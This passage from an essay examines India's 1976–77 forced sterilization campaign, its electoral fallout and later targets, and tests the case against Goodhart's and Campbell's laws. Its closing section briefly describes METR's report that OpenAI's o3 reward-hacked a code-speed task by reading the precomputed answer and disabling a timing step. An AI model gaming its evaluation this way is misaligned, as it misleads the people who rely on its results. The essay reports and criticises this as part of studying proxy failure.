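### The election of March 1977

Indira Gandhi unexpectedly called an election in January 1977, released opposition leaders and lifted press censorship. The sterilization drive stopped almost at once, but newspapers could now report on it. By one count, 274 articles in the six weeks before the vote treated family planning as a problem. The opposition used a slogan urging men to vote Indira out and save their manhood.

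Congress won 154 seats in the 1977 election, down from 352 in 1971. Pelras and Renk show that the party lost the largest share of its seats in the states that had exceeded their sterilization targets by the most, and that turnout also tended to rise more in those states. Congress won no seats in Haryana or Delhi and only one of 40 in Madhya Pradesh. It won all 11 seats it contested in Kerala, which had missed its target.

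The pattern does not hold among the states in the middle. According to Ministry of Home Affairs figures, Karnataka and Andhra Pradesh reached 200 and 185 per cent of their targets, while Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh and Bihar reached between 208 and 227 per cent. Despite these similar figures, Congress won 67 of the 70 seats in the two southern states and one of the 164 in the three northern ones. The number of operations therefore cannot explain the election result by itself. Southern officials may have used less force to get similar numbers, or the opposition may have been weaker in the south.

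Voters had grievances besides sterilization. The police arrested 676 politicians on the first night of the Emergency, and Amnesty International estimated that the government jailed 140,000 people. Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package* notes that many Indians associate the period with the slum demolitions around Turkman Gate in Delhi, where police fired on protesters. These abuses are hard to separate from sterilization because they tended to happen in the same places. The more coercive half of the states in Pelras and Renk's data also accounted for 64 per cent of the complaints about arrests, detention and abuse of power.

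The main opposition parties also fought the election together, as the Janata Party, so votes against Congress were no longer split between rival candidates. Congress's share of the vote fell from about 44 to 35 per cent, but because India elects its members from single-member constituencies, the party lost more than half its seats.

An encyclopedia article from EBSCO calls the excesses of the family planning drive, especially forced sterilization, decisive in the election. That is plausible for the north. Most families never had a member in jail, but in a state like Haryana almost everyone must have known someone who had to fill a quota or get a sterilization certificate. Still, nobody can say how Congress would have done against a united opposition without the sterilizations.

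It is also unclear how long voters held the campaign against Congress. Sur estimates that the Emergency cost the party about four percentage points of the vote in later elections and made its candidates up to 28 points less likely to win. He finds larger losses in states with more excess sterilizations, continuing up to 2019. Pelras and Renk also compare states, but they find a clear link only in 1977 and perhaps in 1989, when Congress was caught up in a corruption scandal. Sur attributes the losses to more candidates standing against Congress. Since the party faced many new rivals after 1977, his long-run estimates probably include losses that had little to do with sterilization.

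The Janata government collapsed in 1979, and Indira Gandhi won the January 1980 election with 353 seats, including 51 of the 85 in Uttar Pradesh.

### Targets after 1977

In April 1977 the Janata government issued a new population policy that rejected compulsion but, according to Gulhati, kept many other features of the 1976 policy. The government also renamed the Department of Family Planning the Department of Family Welfare. Targets continued after the change of government and after Gandhi returned to power. The plan for 1985–90 called for 31 million sterilizations, and Townsend and Khan write that most states again used revenue and rural development staff to help find patients.

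After the Emergency, health workers turned away from vasectomy, and most sterilization patients were women. By 2015–16, 36 per cent of married women relied on their own sterilization for contraception and only 0.3 per cent on their husband's, according to survey figures in Outlook India.

The central government formally abolished targets for particular methods of contraception in 1996, but many state and local officials went on setting them informally. Townsend and Khan had reported in 1993 that these officials wanted to know how to get the work done without targets. Sterilization camps also continued, with more than 700 reported deaths from botched operations between 2009 and 2012.

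In November 2014 a surgeon operated on 83 women at a camp in Bilaspur district, in the central state of Chhattisgarh. Each woman was due to receive about Rs 1,400. Thirteen of them died and 14 more became seriously ill, according to The BMJ's *Medical negligence and substandard drugs caused deaths in Indian sterilisation programme* (2015). A judicial commission blamed medical negligence and substandard drugs. Population Foundation of India (2014), which took part in a fact-finding visit that month, puts the death toll at 16.

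In September 2016, the Supreme Court ruled in a case that Devika Biswas, a health activist, had brought over a sterilization camp held in a Bihar school. *Mistreatment and Coercion* (2018), a book by the Socio-Legal Information Centre (SLIC), summarizes the judgment. The court told the central government to get the states to end sterilization camps within three years. It also told the states not to set targets that could lead health workers to force people into the operation.

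The practice continued after the ruling. In February 2020 the government of Madhya Pradesh threatened to withhold the pay of health workers who failed to bring in men for vasectomies. The government withdrew the order within days, after critics compared it to the Emergency.

Indian women now have about two children on average, down from more than five in the early 1970s. But Singh and Vincent wrote in June 2026 that family planning in India still depends heavily on sterilization, mostly of women.

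In August 2025 a member of parliament asked the government whether its records distinguished voluntary from forced sterilizations during the Emergency, and whether the victims had received any compensation. The Ministry of Home Affairs replied with the Shah Commission's figures and did not address either point.

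## Whether the case fits Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and specification gaming

### Three versions of the idea

In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Each bank chose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and those for the targeted measures had failed worst. At a conference in Sydney that year, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, generalized from this: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line based on "limited empirical observation".

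Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, set out two "pessimistic laws" in a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes, republished as Campbell (2011). "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures." Under his second law, the more an indicator is used this way, the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". For example, some American police departments had to show that they solved a high share of crimes. A burglar caught in the act could then get a lighter sentence by confessing to other burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. This made the crime statistics less accurate and the treatment of offenders less just.

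The most commonly quoted wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, in a discussion of university examinations, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law*, by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, reproduces this wording, which covers both Goodhart's and Campbell's earlier versions. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2018) distinguishes the two, writing that Goodhart noticed that an inference can fail when the rules change, and Campbell that people exploit a measure when they have a stake in it. Goodhart's kind of failure can happen without any cheating.

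Goodhart's own wording fits India poorly because it requires an observed regularity, and nobody had shown to what extent births in India fell as sterilizations rose. Gopalaswami had calculated the link theoretically, and Gulhati conceded that nobody could measure the programme's effect.

Campbell's second law fits much better. His closest example to the Indian case is the Vietnam War, when the American military judged units by enemy body counts. It had introduced the body count as a more honest figure than earlier estimates of enemy losses. Senior officers passed the pressure for high counts down to field commanders, and Campbell blames that pressure for the massacre of villagers at My Lai. The bodies there were real, as were most of India's operations, so checking the count's accuracy would not have prevented the harm in either case.

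### The goal behind the count

The argument for treating the campaign as an example of these laws has four steps:

1. The government wanted fewer births and counted operations instead.
2. It rewarded and punished officials according to the count.
3. Officials raised the count in ways that did little for the goal.
4. The target therefore defeated its own purpose.

The government wanted fewer births because it believed this would reduce poverty. Some historians put more weight on that belief than on the targets. Williams (2014), in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, draws on the Shah Commission's archive to argue that the government intended family planning as a technocratic fix for poverty. She says people have forgotten this motive and remember only arbitrary "excess". Matthew Connelly, a historian of the population control movement, stresses continuity with earlier decades, and titled his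 2006 article on them *Population Control in India: Prologue to the Emergency Period*.

This is a good objection to the view that a badly chosen number caused the whole campaign. But it supports the first step of the argument, since leaders could treat an operation as progress against poverty only because they already believed the two were connected. Ideology also can't explain why so many people took part. A schoolteacher in Bihar might look for patients because he needed his salary, whatever he thought about population growth.

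The objection that the operations served other goals directly is harder to answer. Aiyar (2025), in *The Emergency and Politics of the Body*, writes that Sanjay Gandhi needed to consolidate his power within Congress and used family planning to do it. A high count was useful in itself for that purpose, at least until the election. Her Hindustan Times article also cites Christophe Jaffrelot and Pratinav Anil, who see elements of eugenics in the campaign and say it targeted minorities and lower castes. If they are right, some officials' goal was to sterilize these people, and the count measured that well. The raid on Uttawar fits that reading. But the quotas also gave officials a reason to take whoever was easiest to reach, which in practice meant the poor.

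Manheim points out that Goodhart and Campbell both assumed a coherent goal. India's leaders had several goals, and the campaign is an example of a failed proxy only when judged against the one they announced.

### Why earlier targets did less damage

Officials' pay and posts depended on the number of sterilizations. But India had set sterilization targets since the 1960s without using force on the scale it did in 1976, so targets alone can't explain the coercion.

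The timing supports this objection. By the end of October 1976 the states had passed the ministry's target for the whole year, but more than three million operations, and the raid on Uttawar, came later. The states' own higher targets and the competition between chief ministers explain those operations better than the national target does.

The Emergency also removed limits on what officials could do to reach a target. Neth discusses a mathematical model in *Against Proxy Optimization* that helps show why this matters. Suppose a person values two things, *x* and *y*, equally, has limited resources, and starts with 3 of each. If she then maximizes *x* alone, *x* rises to about 4.25 and *y* falls to zero, so the total drops from 6 to about 4.25. In general, when everything competes for the same resources, maximizing a proxy pushes whatever the proxy leaves out to its lowest possible level.

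How much harm this does depends on how low *y* can fall. If something prevents *y* from falling below 2, the same resources allow *x* to reach only 4, and the total stays at 6. In India, *x* was the number of operations, and *y* was what nobody counted, such as consent and clean surgery. The Emergency removed much of the protection that courts and newspapers had given *y*, while the pressure to raise *x* increased.

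Sterilization targets cause some damage even in a functioning democracy. Human Rights Watch's *Ending India's Sterilization Targets* (2014) describes health workers in Gujarat who faced salary cuts or dismissal if they missed informal targets. Many tried to persuade or coerce women into sterilization. The targets thus led to pressure and careless surgery in ordinary times, and during the Emergency officials could also use the police.

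### What the extra operations achieved

The third step of the argument, that officials raised the count in ways that did little for the goal, is only partly true. Campbell describes an American employment office where staff who were judged by how many people they placed in jobs concentrated on the easiest cases. India's officials likewise recruited many couples who were near the end of their childbearing years, but most of the people sterilized could otherwise still have had children.

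The number of sterilizations could have risen much faster than the benefits. In an invented example, a district sterilizes 1,000 volunteers in the first year. In the second, its quota doubles, and staff meet the increase mostly by sterilizing people from couples who are past having children.

| Invented district | Operations | Further births expected per couple | Births averted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
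| Year 1: volunteers | 1,000 | 1.5 | 1,500 |
| Year 2: volunteers | 1,000 | 1.5 | 1,500 |
| Year 2: couples past childbearing | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 2: younger couples | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Year 2: total | 2,000 | 0.85 | 1,700 |

The number of operations doubles, but the number of births averted rises by 13 per cent. If the methods used in the second year also frighten 300 other couples away from contraception, and each has one more child as a result, the district averts a net 1,400 births, fewer than before it doubled the quota.

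India's real figures were less extreme than the invented ones. The patients' average age was about 35, so it is unlikely that close to four-fifths of the additional operations were useless.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these failures into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four occur in the Indian case, though they did very different amounts of damage.

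Regressional failure occurs because a score reflects both the thing that matters and some error, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks large errors. Haryana, for example, reached 427 per cent of its target, but the figure would have been 299 per cent if the ministry had not cut the target. Such errors could mislead someone ranking the states, but they did little harm by themselves.

Extremal failure happens when a relationship that holds in the normal range breaks down far outside it. In a normal year, officials looked for one to three million patients, many of whom at least accepted the payment. Eight million was far more than the number of willing people they could find. It is unclear whether this reduced the births averted per operation, because a man the police seized may have wanted more children than a volunteer did. The effect on other people is clearer, because the campaign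 made whole villages afraid of health workers, which ordinary camps had not done.

In the causal kind of Goodhart's law, two things go together because of a third, and forcing a change in one does not change the other. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives an invented example about population growth. Births tend to follow sales of wedding rings, so a government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of rings, and couples marry and have children without them. Similarly, couples who already wanted small families were more likely to seek sterilization, and forcing it on others did not make them want small families. But a vasectomy, unlike a shortage of rings, does prevent births, so this explains only part of the disappointing result.

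The adversarial kind fits best. It arises when the people a measure is meant to guide have their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story of a reward for dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras and kill them for the money. An incentive makes people care about the number, and they look for ways to raise it that the incentive's designer had not allowed for, as the teachers who bought sterilization cases did.

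### What the leaders knew

In the cobra story, the authorities fail to foresee what people will do, but India's leaders cannot claim that they did not expect coercion. The deputy health minister gave parliament a list of penalties for large families, and central officials congratulated states that had exceeded their targets. Lower-level officials were not deceiving the leaders about the basic method.

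Goodhart writes that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may tolerate manipulation so that they can claim a "success". That describes a government that ignores padded figures or bought certificates fairly well, but it is too mild for one that had openly discussed compulsion. Karan Singh's policy statement shows that he had considered whether people should have a choice and was prepared to take that choice away. He thought the loss of consent was justified, and the number of operations had not hidden it from him.

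Goodhart's law describes a mistake about measurement, and a better measure would have fixed only part of what went wrong. This is the most serious weakness in using the case as an example of the law. If the ministry had counted births averted instead of operations, officials would have had more reason to seize young men with one child, like the villager in Uttawar who pleaded with the doctor. Protecting patients required a rule against forced sterilization and courts that would enforce it.

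The leaders probably misjudged how much the campaign would hurt them politically. Indira Gandhi called an election she did not have to call and lost it, which suggests that she did not know how much voters in the north resented the campaign. Newspapers could have reported this resentment if she had not censored them. The sterilization figures did not measure it, because each operation counted the same whether the patient was willing or angry.

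### Useless or harmful

The claim that the target "defeated its purpose" could mean that the extra operations achieved nothing, or that they made things worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of the law. In their model, the measure *M* equals the goal *G* plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are rare and *M* loses its value as a guide very slowly. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of *G*, then among the top scores a higher *M* goes with a lower *G*, and pushing *M* further does harm.

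Nobody has the data to fit these curves to Indian districts, but the evidence on births suggests something close to the weak form. Neither Pelras and Renk nor Singh and Vincent found clear evidence that the campaign lowered the birth rate, although the operations must have prevented some births.

A backlash lasting only a few years could have cancelled that gain. Surgeons performed about 5.5 million more sterilizations in 1976–77 than in the year before, but in 1977–78 they performed at least 1.6 million fewer than in 1975–76. If the shortfall had stayed that large, it would have offset the extra operations in about three and a half years. This estimate is rough because it treats all operations as equally useful and ignores other contraceptives.

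*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses a stricter test. In its strong form of the law, the goal falls to its lowest possible value, and India came nowhere near that. The paper also describes a "benign" form, in which the measure stops being informative but the goal still reaches its best value. India does not fit this form either, because the birth rate stayed well above the official goal.

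The strong form fits better when the campaign is judged against a health ministry's wider goals. The ministry also wanted parents to vaccinate their children and couples to trust its clinics. Family planning declined immediately, and the comparison of siblings suggests that vaccination did too, though with more uncertainty. Those losses, the deaths and the forced operations make the campaign harmful overall, even on a generous estimate of the births it prevented.

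### The comparison with AI systems

Writers on proxies seem to have made little use of the case. Manheim and Garrabrant chose the cobra story, and Campbell, writing in the year of the campaign, used Soviet factories that made only the largest nails when the state judged them by weight. *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses the sterilizations at length, including the quotas and the gold medals, but to make a point about ideas and coercion: people reject eugenics because of forced sterilization, yet do not hold India's much larger campaign against the environmentalists who supported it. The Indian case would illustrate a perverse incentive better than the cobra story in at least one respect, because officials' own letters document the quotas, while Manheim and Garrabrant themselves call the cobra story "supposed".

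AI researchers call it specification gaming when a system satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats the purpose. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It had asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a faster version of a piece of code. o3's program searched the running test for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already computed, and returned it. It also switched off a step that the software needed to time the program accurately.

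The teacher who bought a case, like o3, got credit without doing the work that the credit was supposed to represent. But in most of the campaign, the surgeons did operate. A forced vasectomy fully met the ministry's specification, and the harm came from what the specification left out.

The people in charge also reacted differently. METR's staff treated o3's result as cheating once they had read the code, whereas India's leaders knew about the pressure and praised the totals. The threat of punishment also helps explain what Indian officials did, but not what o3 did. A teacher who refused to take part could lose months of pay, which matters in judging how much blame he deserves.

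Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance how hard developers can push a general-purpose AI system towards its objective before the results turn harmful, so developers need to set a limit beforehand. India's experience shows one difficulty with this advice. The ministry's target of 4.26 million sterilizations could have served as a limit, but leaders rewarded the states that exceeded it.

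Mistakes were also much harder to undo in India because surgeons in 1976 did not reverse vasectomies, whereas METR could discard o3's score and run the test again.
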